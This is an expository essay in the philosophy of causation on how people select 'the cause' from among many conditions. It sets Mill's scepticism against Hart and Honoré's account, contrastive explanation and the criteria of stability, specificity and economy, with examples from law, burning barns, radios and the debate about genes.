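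The order of events matters as well. Suppose a careless driver runs over a pedestrian, and a falling tree kills the victim on the way to hospital. The tree's fall is a coincidence, so the driver did not cause the death. But if the tree had injured the pedestrian just before the car arrived, the driver would have caused the death, even if the pedestrian would have survived the car alone. Courts make the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a victim's existing condition, however freakish, does not relieve a defendant of liability, but a freakishly large natural event that intervenes later does.

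More strangely, what people know can affect whether we call them the cause. If two people leave identical small fires burning and only one knows that a hurricane is coming, Hart and Honoré's account implies that only that person caused the forest to burn down. Lipton says this sounds perverse, though he thinks the account describes our ordinary judgements correctly. What each person knew is a fact about that person, and it makes no difference to how the fire spread.

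### Cases the requirements get wrong

Lipton agrees that voluntary acts and abnormal events are often causes, but he objects that the requirements exclude many other causes and include some mere conditions.

Many causes are normal. The sun warms a rock, as it does every day. A man changes jobs for better pay, and wanting more money is not unusual. An old man dies of pneumonia, as old people often do. Hart and Honoré could answer that pneumonia is a departure from the usual state of the man's lungs. Such an answer is harder to find for Lipton's small son, who dropped his food because he wasn't paying attention, since small children are often inattentive. That kind of answer also doesn't help with Mill's stone, which sank because it was denser than water, as it had always been.

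Hart and Honoré noticed that in everyday life people mostly ask about unusual events. Such events generally have abnormal causes, which is why their account so often gives the right answer. But people who leave out the sun when asked why a rock is warm still think the sun warmed it. They assume the questioner already knows that and wants to know something else. Mill explained most omissions this way.

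Lipton also doubts that abnormality explains the disagreements about the famine and the indigestion. If most people had ulcers, the man's ulcer would be statistically normal. The doctor could still use it to explain why he gets indigestion and people without ulcers do not, because the ulcer is a difference between him and them.

In another of his cases, which Hart and Honoré themselves discuss, a driver speeds for a while, slows down to a normal speed and later collides with a lorry at a crossroads. If he hadn't been speeding, he would have arrived later and missed the lorry. So the speeding was abnormal, the accident would not have happened without it, and on Hart and Honoré's main conditions no later event defeats it. Yet nobody would call it a cause of the accident. Hart and Honoré saw that the speeding had not made an accident more likely, since the driver was just as likely to meet a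 lorry at one moment as at another. The three requirements leave out this idea, but Lipton includes it in his own account.

The requirements also exclude a condition that seems to be a cause. In one case, a defendant negligently left a lift shaft open and unguarded. A lad who knew the lift was not there pretended to be its operator and invited the plaintiff to step in, which he did. The defendant was not liable for the injuries, and on Hart and Honoré's account the lad's deliberate act prevents the negligence from counting as a cause. Lipton thinks the open shaft was still a cause, especially if the lad had found the opportunity irresistible. If the lad had been determined to do harm and would have found another way, the open shaft would have made little difference. People can accept that the open shaft was a cause and still hold only the lad responsible. At least in this case, the rule about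 later acts seems to be a better guide to who is responsible for an injury than to what caused it.

### Causation and responsibility

Wright (2008), in *The Nightmare and the Noble Dream*, makes a similar complaint about the whole account. He calls Hart and Honoré's principles "allegedly causal" because they cover attributions of legal responsibility as well as natural causation. He considers the attempt to find these principles in ordinary language an "abject failure" that still confuses lawyers about how causation relates to responsibility. The attempt especially puzzles him because Hart was then defending legal positivism, which holds that law has no necessary connection with morality.

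Hart and Honoré had a partial answer. They held that saying someone caused a harm gives a reason to hold that person responsible, though it may not be a sufficient one. Dray recounts their example of a person in New York City who negligently starts a fire at home, which spreads to the neighbour's house and then along the row. New York law made the person liable only for the first neighbouring house, but Hart and Honoré point out that a legal limit on liability cannot change what the fire caused.

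Dray agrees with Hart and Honoré that we can name a cause without first deciding who was responsible. But if some neighbours helped to spread the fire, we may have to decide whether their acts were voluntary or abnormal enough to break the causal connection, and that can involve values. So separating causation from responsibility does not keep value judgements out of causation altogether.

Summers defends a revised version of Hart and Honoré's account. He concedes that they relied on their own sense of how people talk, but points out that their critics did the same when offering counterexamples. Psychologists have since tested the principles. McClure and colleagues, for example, adapted the bracken fire example and found that people gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to a wind that did so.

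Hart and Honoré concentrated on what is statistically abnormal. The main revision to their account is to include acts that break a rule, because experiments have shown that people also tend to select these as causes, even when many people break the rule. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton objected that courts often treat a breach of a required standard as a cause although such breaches are common. Summers replies that ordinary people do this too, so the practice does not show that judges have abandoned common sense for policy.

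His evidence counts against the charge that common sense is too vague to guide anyone, and it makes Mill's word "capricious" harder to defend. It does not show that judges should follow common sense, and he does not claim that it does. He also leaves open how well the revised principles fit the decided cases.

The experiments may support part of Wright's complaint. Some psychologists think people select a breach of a rule as the cause because they find it easier to imagine the person having kept the rule. Others think people first blame the rule-breaker and then call the blameworthy act the cause. Hart and Honoré denied that people select an act merely because it is reprehensible, and Summers thinks it is too early to decide. But if blame does come first, finding that someone caused a harm cannot be an independent reason for holding them responsible, because that finding already includes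 a judgement of blame.

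## Explaining why this happened rather than that

Lipton thinks the peasant and the World Food Authority name different causes of the Indian famine because they are answering different questions. The peasant explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the Authority explains why it happened in India rather than elsewhere. The wife who blames the parsnips and the doctor who blames the ulcer differ in the same way.

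Philosophers call an explanation contrastive when it answers a question of the form "Why this rather than that?", where "that" is the contrast case, or foil. People often leave the contrast unsaid, which can cause misunderstandings. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, repeats a joke about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a prison priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton answered, "that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than grocery stores.

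### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, identifies a why-question Q with three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the statement the asker assumes is true. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which specifies what sort of reason the asker wants.

Suppose an engineer asks why a conductor in a power station is warped. The topic is that it is warped. The contrast class may include the possibility that it kept its shape, or that a different conductor warped instead. The relevant factors may be the events that led up to the warping, such as someone closing a switch. If everyone already knows those events, the engineer may want the standing conditions that allowed them to have this effect, such as a strong magnetic field.

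An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". On van Fraassen's analysis, this means that P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A bears the relation R to P and X. If both conductors warped, nobody can explain why this one warped rather than that one, because the question falsely assumes that only this one did.

When the contrast changes, the kind of reason that explains the event often changes too. Eve's offer of an apple may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear. To explain why he ate it rather than refusing it, we would look for his motives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* points out that hunger may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but not why he preferred it to the other fruits.

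Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it favours the topic over its alternatives, so a good answer need not make the topic probable. To adapt his example, suppose that ten outcomes each have a 9.9 per cent chance and another 990 share the remaining 1 per cent. New information lowers the chance of one of the ten to 9 per cent and leaves the other 999 outcomes to share 91 per cent equally. That outcome is now less likely than before, but about a hundred times as likely as any other.

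### One barn and two contrasts

In 1983 Germund Hesslow argued that when people select a cause, they are explaining a difference between a case and whatever they have chosen to compare it with. Ylikoski reports Hesslow's example of a barn that catches fire, which we may compare with similar barns that did not burn or with the same barn at earlier times.

Suppose a farmer burns stubble today in the field between two wooden barns, and the wind blows sparks into both. One barn has been full of dry hay since August, and it burns down. The other is empty, and the sparks go out on its earth floor. Nobody burned stubble yesterday.

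| | This barn today | This barn yesterday | The neighbouring barn today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks blew in | yes | no | yes |
| There was dry hay inside | yes | yes | no |
| There was oxygen | yes | yes | yes |
| The barn burned down | yes | no | no |

If someone asks why the barn burned today and not yesterday, the answer is the sparks, since the hay was there on both days. If they ask instead why this barn burned and the one next to it did not, the answer is the hay, since sparks blew into both. Oxygen is not the answer to either question, but the fire needed all three, so all three are causally relevant whichever question we ask.

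Lipton's general rule, the difference condition, is that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no *corresponding* event in the case where Q did not happen. Broadbent's *A Reverse Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (2007) quotes the rule from Lipton's book *Inference to the Best Explanation* and illustrates it with Able and Baker, who both propose to Suzy. She accepts Able. Able's proposal was a cause of her accepting him, but it cannot explain why she accepted him rather than Baker, because Baker proposed too.

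Investigators can check both answers about the barn. If a farmhand remembers that sparks also blew in yesterday, the sparks do not explain why the fire broke out today, and the investigators should look for another change, such as yesterday's rain drying up. If the neighbouring barn's floor has no scorch marks, perhaps no sparks reached it, and the sparks may explain the difference between the two barns after all.

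In the comparison with the neighbour, both barns could have burned. Lipton accepts contrasts of this kind, but Ylikoski thinks the alternatives in a why-question must exclude one another. He would take the question to be why this barn burned rather than staying intact, as its neighbour did. On his reading, the neighbour only shows what might have happened to this barn. Citing the hay as the cause then implies that this barn would have survived without it, so investigators have to establish that the hay mattered as well as that the other barn had none.

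### Mill's examples as answers to different questions

Many of Mill's examples look less capricious once we supply a contrast. People who say that a stone sank because it was denser than water are explaining why it sank rather than floated. Throwing it in doesn't explain this, because a log thrown in would have floated. But the throw does explain why the stone is at the bottom of the pond rather than on the bank. The slip explains why the man fell from the ladder this time rather than climbing down safely as usual, but his weight doesn't, because he weighed the same every time.

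Mill's best evidence that we choose causes capriciously was that people sometimes call one condition of an event the cause and sometimes another. This variation doesn't support his claim if each choice correctly answers one question and would be a wrong answer to another.

Mill had a method for finding such answers. Ylikoski notes that Lipton's condition closely resembles Mill's Method of Difference, which shows that a condition was relevant by comparing a case where the effect occurred with one where it didn't. If the two cases differ in only one relevant respect, that difference is also the condition to name when explaining why they turned out differently.

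Contrastive answers also don't need the complete cause. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and most of them never get it. In an example of Lipton's that Ylikoski discusses, John has paresis and his brother Tom does not. We can explain why John has it rather than Tom, because only John had syphilis. We cannot explain why John got it when most other people with untreated syphilis did not, but that is a different question. Mill would be right to call "because he had syphilis" an incomplete statement of the cause of John's paresis, but it is a complete answer to the question about the brothers.

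This reply to Mill needs evidence that people have such contrasts in mind. The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that someone who asks why something happened is often just puzzled by it and isn't thinking of any alternative. Ylikoski responds that the contrastive view concerns what an explanation can explain, whatever the asker was thinking. That may defend the contrastive view, but it doesn't help much against Mill, because if we work out the contrast only after hearing the explanation, we can find one that makes almost any choice of cause look sensible. To show that people are not capricious, we would have to identify the contrast first and then check whether their choice fits it.

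Mill could also accept everything said about the barn and keep his main conclusion, since neither the sparks nor the hay is the cause of the fire whatever question we ask.

### Contrasts within causation

Lipton uses contrasts to choose among conditions that were already relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schaffer makes contrasts part of causation itself. He holds that causation relates four things, in the form "*c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**".

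An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out the arguments for this view, including one from Hitchcock. Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Her moderate smoking was a cause of the cancer compared with not smoking, but it made cancer less likely compared with heavy smoking. Hitchcock concludes that there is no fact about whether moderate smoking causes cancer until we say what we are comparing it with. The effect may need a contrast as well. If Pablo chooses blue paint rather than red, his choice causes the canvas to be blue rather than red, but not blue rather than green.

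Schaffer's view also helps with absences, which troubled Mill, because we no longer have to say that anything followed from a mere negation. Suppose a gardener watches television and the flowers wilt. On the four-part view, the gardener's watching television rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than bloom. Similarly, whatever Mill's sentinel was doing that night, his doing it rather than keeping watch allowed the enemy to surprise the army.

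Defenders of the ordinary two-part view reply that they can answer the question about Jane directly. On their view, her smoking caused her cancer if she would not have got it without smoking moderately. They add that "the short circuit caused the fire" sounds complete although it mentions no contrast. But a sentence can sound complete and still leave out a contrast, as "Ann prefers chocolate" does by not mentioning what she prefers it to.

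The answer to Mill does not depend on whether Schaffer is right. Even if he is, several four-part statements are true of the barn, and someone still has to choose which to mention. One is that the sparks blowing in rather than missing the barn caused it to burn today rather than stand as it did yesterday. Another is that the loft being full rather than empty caused the barn to burn rather than survive like its neighbour.

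### Whether anything can explain anything

Van Fraassen lets the context supply the relevance relation. Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, first published in 1987, object that he needs further constraints to avoid a theory on which "anything goes". They argue that if any relation can count as relevant, then for any two true statements there is some context in which the first is the only explanation of the second.

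In their example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then count as an answer. The topic is true and the contrast class is sensible, so the fault must lie in the relevance relation.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen had already ruled this out. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and he used context only to select among the scientifically relevant factors. Astral influence is not part of accepted science, so we should reject the question. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks Salmon and Kitcher misunderstood the role of context.

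This reply lets van Fraassen reject the astrological answer in 1963, but it depends on what scientists accept at the time. Lloyd and Anderson argue that we have no other way to find out which relations are objective. They may be right, but a whole scientific community could accept a false theory. If all scientists believed in astral influence, they would be justified in giving the astrological answer, but the planets would still have made no difference to when Kennedy died.

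To answer Mill, then, we need the stricter requirement that the outcome really depended on the condition cited. Ylikoski accepts this and holds that explanations track objective relations of dependence. People may ask whatever question they like, but in his view those relations determine whether an answer is adequate.

The same requirement makes sense of a puzzling story that van Fraassen tells. Normally a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse. In the story, a maid says that the owner killed the woman he loved and built a tower where she died. He made it so high, she says, because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. Here the shadow seems to explain the height, but the height depended on the owner's *wish* for a long shadow, and the shadow's actual length still depended on the height. The context changed which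 dependence the listener wanted to hear about without reversing either one.

### When several differences remain

A contrast can leave more than one condition to name. Suppose the neighbouring barn was empty and its owner was also standing by with a hose. The barn that burned had hay in it and nobody on guard, and it would have survived if either of these had been different. Both conditions explain why it burned and its neighbour did not, and the comparison gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. A third barn that had hay and a guard could show that guarding was enough to save a full barn, but the hay would still be a difference between the first two.

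The problem is worse if the contrast is merely that the event did not happen. In Mill's example of the tied assembly, someone may ask why the bill passed rather than failed. Losing any one of the votes in favour would have defeated it, and the person asking has not specified which of these possible defeats to compare with what happened.

Some differences turn out not to matter, and philosophers have proposed several ways to remove them:

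- Lipton requires a cause to make the effect significantly more likely, which rules out the earlier speeding of the driver who met a lorry at a crossroads.
- Van Fraassen discusses a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. If Janet applied to the history department and failed to get in, her choice of department explains this better than her sex does. Once we know the department, her sex makes her rejection no more likely.
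- Ylikoski requires a mechanism by which the condition led to one outcome rather than the other. If the two barns were also different colours, the colour explains nothing unless it affected how they burned.

None of these tests lets us choose between the hay and the lack of a guard, because both mattered. According to Ylikoski, Lipton suggests further preferences, such as favoring causes that give us new information. An investigator who already knows about the hay will want to hear that nobody was on guard. But this is Mill's own rule that we name what the hearer needs to know, so the contrastive account has not replaced his explanation here.

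### How to criticise a contrast

Mill could ask what justifies the choice of contrast. If nothing does, the choice of a cause is still arbitrary, because it depends on the contrast.

Ylikoski lists five sources of contrasts that Hesslow distinguished. We may compare a case with what usually happens to similar things, how the same thing was before, a theoretical ideal (such as a perfect market or a healthy organism), what we expected, or what somebody ought to have done. The list shows that contrasts have identifiable sources, but it doesn't include a rule for choosing among them. Some explanations of machine-learning predictions also need a standard of comparison, called a baseline.

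Lipton thinks that a theory of explanation need not say why people are interested in one contrast rather than another, but Broadbent objects that a theory of causal selection must. Suppose an arsonist burns down a warehouse. If we compare the fire with the warehouse standing unburned, the arsonist's act is a difference between the two cases and the builder's work is not. If we compare the fire with there having been no warehouse at all, as someone might in a study of crime in industrial and residential areas, the builder's work is a difference too. Yet we send only the arsonist to prison, so a court cannot treat the choice between these comparisons as a matter of taste.

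A contrast can be bad in several ways, one of which is to assume something false. If this barn also burned yesterday, we cannot explain why it burned today and not yesterday. If someone asks why it burned when most barns full of dry hay survive a shower of sparks, we can check whether most of them do.

The alternatives may also have too little to do with each other. Ylikoski quotes Elliott Sober's example of asking why the composer Kodály was a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian. He could have been both, and no single process would have made him one instead of the other. Lipton requires the two cases to have largely similar histories. Ylikoski finds this requirement vague but doubts that anyone has improved much on it.

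Similarity also helps us discover causes. To find out what caused the famine in India, we might compare India with a similar country that had no famine. Any other difference between the two is a good candidate for the cause, whereas comparing India with a very different country would leave us with too many candidates. Lipton concludes that the ordinary distinction between causes and mere conditions is not arbitrary, because the comparisons people use to draw it also help them find causes.

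Finally, a contrast may not suit the purpose of the enquiry. The court wants to know whether the defendant's conduct made the difference between the warehouse burning and standing. Comparing the warehouse with an empty plot does not help answer that question, though it may help someone who studies where crimes occur.

Broadbent proposes that, by default, we should find the cause of an event by considering what would have been different if the event had not happened. If a match in an ordinary room had not lit, we would suppose that nobody had struck it properly, not that the room had no oxygen. If the warehouse had not burned, we would suppose that nobody had set fire to it, and it would hardly occur to us that nobody had built it.

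For the barn, this default seems to favour the sparks. The hay had been there since August, so if the barn had not burned today, the most likely reason would be that no sparks blew in. But Broadbent accepts that context affects which alternative we should consider, and in a chemistry lesson we might well consider a room without oxygen. A farmer deciding where to store next year's hay has good reason to compare the two barns, and for that farmer the hay is the right answer.

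## Stability, specificity and economy as marks of a better explanation

When someone throws a brick through a window, people cite the throw as the cause, not the absence of a wall in front of the glass, though a wall would also have saved the window. They don't seem to have any contrast in mind. In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall uses this example against accounts that base causal selection on a contrast or a causal field. Such accounts do not explain why people would keep choosing contrasts that favour bricks over missing walls.

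Franklin-Hall and others look to differences among the causes themselves for a reason to pick one. Even if all the conditions were equally indispensable, as Mill held, one may lead to the effect in more circumstances than another, or control it more finely. If such differences do not depend on who is asking and make some explanations better than others, Mill was wrong to say that the choice has no scientific ground.

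### Stability

Woodward calls a causal relationship stable to the degree that it would still hold under different background conditions. One of his examples is malnutrition, which kills in combination with any one of many infections. Suppose a malnourished child catches measles and dies. Both conditions were necessary for the death, but malnutrition would also have killed the child in combination with pneumonia, whereas measles would not have killed a well-fed child.

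An invented example shows how stability differs from abnormality. Ten infections, including measles, are going round a district, and each child has a one-in-five chance of catching each one, independently of the others. Every infection is fatal to malnourished children but not to well-fed ones, and six children in ten are malnourished. A malnourished child has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of escaping all ten infections, so malnutrition leads to death in about 89 per cent of cases. Measles leads to death in only 60 per cent, because the other children who catch it are well fed. Malnutrition is the more stable cause, but a rule that favoured the statistically abnormal condition would pick measles because it is rarer.

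If measles were the only infection in the district, malnutrition would lead to death in 20 per cent of cases and measles still in 60 per cent, so measles would be the more stable cause. Which cause is more stable is therefore a matter of fact, but only once we specify the range of circumstances. The more stable cause in one district in one season may not be the more stable cause across the whole world over a century.

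A cause is *robustly sufficient* for an effect if it would have been enough to produce it in many different circumstances. Woodward suggests that people may select causes for their robust sufficiency, though he lists other possible reasons, such as finding the best place to intervene. In the district with ten infections, both reasons favour choosing malnutrition. Feeding the children would prevent all the deaths, whereas eliminating measles would only reduce mortality among malnourished children from 89 to 87 per cent.

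Mill's reviewer of 1850 seems to have had stability in mind, and it fits Mill's definition of a cause better than he might have liked. If the cause is whatever the effect invariably follows, then a condition that the effect follows in most circumstances is closer to being the cause than one it follows in only a few.

However, judging explanations by stability alone favors empty ones. "Something lethal happened to the child" cites a condition that leads to death in every circumstance, but it is uninformative. Franklin-Hall (2016) raises a general objection of this kind in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, arguing that Woodward's approach either gives no reason to prefer abstract explanations to detailed ones or recommends explanations so abstract that they are almost vacuous.

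### The dial and the switch

A radio's on/off switch and tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but the switch only determines whether there is sound, while the dial determines which station plays. Woodward developed an idea of David Lewis's into a definition of this difference, and *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber 2017) examines that definition in detail. Roughly, a cause is specific if it has many possible states, each always produces one particular state of the effect, and few produce the same one. Weber points out that specificity comes in degrees, increasing with the number of states and as the relation between the states of the cause and those of the effect gets closer to one-to-one.

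Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, propose measuring it with information theory. The standard measure of how much one variable tells us about another is their mutual information:

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C)

H(E) is our uncertainty about the effect, in bits, and H(E | C) is the uncertainty that remains once we know how somebody has set the cause. The uncertainty about a variable is the sum of −p log₂ p over all its states, where p is the probability of each state. If a radio is on, its dial setting determines the station, so H(E | C) is zero. H(E | C) is also zero for the switch if the dial stays where it is.

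| What varies | How likely the settings are | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The dial, with the radio on | Eight stations, equally likely | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |
| The switch, with the dial fixed | On and off, equally likely | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| The dial, with the radio on | One station 99% of the time, the other seven sharing 1% equally | about 0.11 bits |
| The switch, with the dial fixed | On 99% of the time, off 1% | about 0.08 bits |

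The wiring is the same in every row. The dial is three times as specific as the switch if all the settings are equally likely. It is only about a ninth as specific if the owner hardly ever changes station but keeps the radio off half the time. If the owner hardly ever changes station and the radio is nearly always on, the dial is again slightly more specific than the switch.

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. If we use how often the owner actually chooses each setting, we can find what accounts for the variation in what the household hears. If we treat all the settings as equally likely, we can find how much control the dial offers. Both results can be correct, but they may rank the dial and the switch differently.

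A single number may also not be enough to measure specificity. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* argues that Woodward's notion has more than one dimension and proposes a second measure to use alongside mutual information.

### Whether DNA is a special cause

Philosophers of biology have used specificity in a dispute about genes. An organism's traits depend on its DNA, but also on many other things in and around its cells. Biologists often emphasize the genes, and supporters of developmental systems theory object that this is unjustified because the causes are on a par. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, saw this as a version of Mill's problem and tried to solve it.

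Waters distinguishes potential difference makers from actual ones. Any causally relevant condition is a potential difference maker. It is an actual difference maker only if it varies in some population and its variation accounts for at least part of the variation in the effect. Suppose some fruit flies in a laboratory have red eyes and others have purple eyes, and the only relevant difference between them is in one gene. That gene is the actual difference maker. Similarly, bacteria need an enzyme called RNA polymerase to copy their DNA into RNA, but the enzyme does not vary, so only differences in the DNA account for the differences among the RNA molecules.

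But the answer depends on the population. Franklin-Hall points out that we could group the same red-eyed fly with flies that share its genes but grew up at different temperatures. If temperature also affects eye colour, temperature is now the actual difference maker, though the fly has not changed.

Waters replies that choosing a population only specifies the effect we want to explain, and everyone agrees that our interests decide that. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, objects that the choice also affects which causes are candidates. For example, eye colour may also depend on whether a certain protein is available. If every fly in the laboratory has the protein, choosing those flies as the population rules it out as a candidate cause. Northcott accepts that the facts determine the answer once we have chosen the population, but earlier theories also allowed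 this, so Waters has not escaped Mill's argument.

Actual difference making doesn't single out DNA in more complicated organisms either. In animals, plants and fungi, splicing agents can cut and join the RNA copy of a gene in different ways, so one gene may give rise to several hundred proteins. Waters counts these agents as actual difference makers too, but thinks DNA is the more specific cause. Weber agrees that changing the DNA sequence could produce far more proteins than changing the splicing.

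As with the radio, the ranking depends on the distribution. A stretch of DNA 1,000 bases long can have any of four bases at each position. If all possible sequences were equally likely, the DNA would have a specificity of 2,000 bits for the RNA copied from it, while a splicing system that selected among 500 equally likely products would have about 9. But nearly all the cells in one person's body have the same sequence for a given gene, so the DNA contributes almost nothing to explaining why two of those cells make different products from that gene, while the splicing may still contribute about 9 bits.

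Stotz (2006) concluded that the specificity of a gene product comes partly from the coding sequence and partly from the molecules that regulate its use. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* argues that such critics have mistaken Waters's main example for his thesis. On this reading, his thesis is that actual variation matters, so he can accept other molecules as specific difference makers. This preserves his criterion but gives up the idea that DNA is unique.

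Weber wants to keep a special role for DNA and messenger RNA (the RNA from which cells make proteins), and he thinks neither criterion gives them one. If only actual variation counts, DNA has no special role in the cells that develop into red blood cells. These cells make only haemoglobin, so their proteins don't vary, yet biologists describe the role of DNA there just as they do elsewhere. Counting every *possible* variation would make transfer RNA, which brings in the amino acids that make up a protein, as specific as DNA, because an experimenter with unlimited powers could make any protein from the same messenger RNA by repeatedly replacing the transfer RNA.

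Weber's solution is to count only "biologically normal" changes, meaning those that natural processes such as mutation could produce and that the organism could survive. DNA sequences vary in this way, whereas the genetic code that transfer RNA implements is almost the same in all living things. Weber says his notion of normality is neither statistical nor a value judgement. But he justifies the restriction by appealing to biology's explanatory goals, and an engineer trying to build a cell with a different genetic code would have good reason to ignore it.

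The dispute so far concerns molecules close to the DNA. *Causal selection in context* (2025) considers traits of the whole organism, for which specificity is an even poorer guide to which causes biologists select. The ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea exposed wood frog tadpoles to gradually increasing danger from predators and found that the tadpoles' body size changed in similarly fine steps, so here the specific cause is in the environment. Huntington's disease is a textbook example of a genetic disease, but both the mutation and the disease are either present or absent. Biologists also experiment by knocking a gene out completely, which is an all-or-nothing change rather than a gradual one.

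### Cheap explanations that make the event stable

Franklin-Hall proposes a single rule that combines stability with a limit on detail. The best explanation of an event gives the largest gain in stability for the least content. The rule works as follows:

1. Start with the complete physical story of what led to the event.
2. Produce candidate explanations by leaving parts of the story out or describing them less precisely, for example by replacing "35 miles per hour" with "over 30 miles per hour".
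3. Work out the *cost* of each candidate, which is the number of ways the world might be that it rules out. Detailed candidates cost more.
4. Go back to an earlier time, imagine various small physical changes, and let events unfold. Count the resulting possible worlds in which the event still happens.
5. Wherever the conditions in the candidate are missing from one of these worlds, put them in, and count again. The increase is the *stability boost*.
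6. Choose the candidate with the highest ratio of boost to cost.

When someone drops a cigarette and starts a forest fire, the cigarette gives a large boost, because it could easily not have fallen there, and once it had, the fire was very likely. Oxygen gives almost none, since it is present in nearly all the possible worlds. In a factory that keeps oxygen out, its presence is unstable, so it becomes part of the explanation. Hart and Honoré reached the same conclusion about a similar case because oxygen was abnormal there. Franklin-Hall bases her conclusion on how easily the oxygen could have been absent, regardless of what anyone considers normal.

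Her account of sex determination in turtles and mammals applies the rule to biology. Biologists say that temperature determines the sex of a turtle, with cooler eggs producing males, and that chromosomes determine the sex of a mammal. Yet both kinds of animal need suitable genes and a suitable environment to develop as they do.

Suppose that in half of 100 nearby possible worlds, a particular male turtle's egg lay in a slightly warmer part of the nest, so the turtle is male in only 50. If we cool the egg in the warmer worlds, the turtle is male in almost all 100, so the low temperature gives a boost of nearly 50. The genes that make turtles respond to temperature this way are present in every world and give no boost. For a male mammal, the Y chromosome could easily have been absent, since another sperm might have fertilised the egg, while conditions in the womb would seldom have been different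 enough to matter. Under the rule, the better explanation is therefore environmental for the turtle and genetic for the mammal. Franklin-Hall concludes that the causes are not on a par, but that genes have no general priority.

Strevens (2007) argues in *Mackie Remixed* that a cause in one sense makes a difference even when a back-up would have produced the effect without it. In the version of Strevens's theory that Franklin-Hall describes, we take a detailed causal model of the event and make it as abstract as possible while it still entails that the event happened. Whatever remains in the model made a difference. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw counts, because a model of how her rock broke it no longer entails the breaking once we delete the throw. But when we explain a forest fire this way, oxygen also remains in the model. To treat it as background,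 the enquirer has to put it in a "framework" of facts that the explanation takes for granted, an idea Strevens adapted from Mackie's causal field. Franklin-Hall's rule leaves out the oxygen without the enquirer having to do this.

Franklin-Hall's account needs a way to rule out contrived descriptions. "Someone dropped a cigarette or lightning struck" is more abstract than either half, so it counts as more economical, and it still makes the fire very likely. The account therefore also requires a description to be cohesive, meaning that one can get from any physical state that fits it to any other by gradual changes, without passing through a state that doesn't fit.

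She also admits that the rule often leaves several conditions to choose from. In one example, an angry driver speeds down a wet lane, hits a bump and crashes into a barn. No single condition made the crash stable, so a complete explanation has to cite the anger, the speed and the wet road. A policeman may mention only the speed and a psychologist only the anger, and she accepts that the choice here depends on context. Weber adds that the rule doesn't help us choose between messenger RNA and transfer RNA, because both seem to give the same boost at the same cost.

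### When the criteria disagree

Suppose the child who caught measles had been badly fed for years, and so was malnourished in all 100 nearby possible worlds. On the earlier figures, the child dies of some infection in about 89 of them. Adding malnutrition changes nothing, because the child is already malnourished in every world. Adding measles wherever it was missing raises deaths to 100, a boost of about 11. Franklin-Hall's rule therefore favours measles, while stability in Woodward's sense still favours malnutrition.

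This is awkward for Franklin-Hall, who wants explanations to cite whatever made the event "bound to happen", which here seems to be the malnutrition. She regards very stable conditions as mere channels for earlier causes, so she might reply that we should start before the family ran short of food, when malnutrition was not yet certain and adding it would give a large boost. But then the selected cause depends on how far back we start, and the facts about the child's death do not determine where to start.

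Specificity may favor a different cause than stability and economy do. People with phenylketonuria (PKU) inherit mutations that stop them breaking down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. *Causal selection in context* notes that the severity of their symptoms closely tracks small differences in how much phenylalanine they eat, and varies much less regularly with which mutation they have. Diet is the more specific cause, but PKU is a standard example of a genetic disease. Stability and economy can explain why. All ordinary diets contain phenylalanine, so the mutations lead to illness on any of them, and a person could more easily have inherited a different gene than grown up on a diet without phenylalanine. However, a doctor whose patients all have the mutations needs to know about their diet, and treats them by changing it.

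So someone has to decide how much weight each criterion gets. Franklin-Hall's ratio is one way to weigh stability against detail, but other formulas are possible. Suppose one explanation has 1 unit of detail and gives a boost of 30, while another has 4 units and gives a boost of 90. Dividing boost by detail ranks the first higher, at 30 to 22.5. If we squared the boost before dividing, because we cared more about making the event nearly certain, the second would rank higher, at 2,025 to 900.

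Franklin-Hall recommends her rule mainly because it matches the explanations scientists give. The match is good evidence that the rule describes their practice, but it doesn't show that a scientist who preferred more detail would be mistaken. She also leaves open whether there is an objective way to count the possibilities an explanation rules out.

The philosopher Lauren Ross accepts that our aims set the standard, but argues that the rest is objective. If the aim is to control a disease, facts about the disease determine which causes give us control. *Causal selection in context* objects that researchers form their aims partly around the causes their methods can already find. Researchers with equipment for altering genes will tend to ask about differences that genes control, and will then cite genes in their answers. Philosophers who look for criteria in the most successful explanations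 are therefore working from a biased sample. The researchers' answers can still be true, but the bias makes the popularity of a kind of cause in science weak evidence that such causes explain better.

### More explanatory or only more useful

A follower of Mill can accept that malnutrition was the more stable cause and still deny that it explains the child's death better than measles does. Malnutrition would also have killed in combination with pneumonia, but that is a fact about deaths that did not happen. Knowing it helps us predict and prevent other deaths, but this death required both malnutrition and measles.

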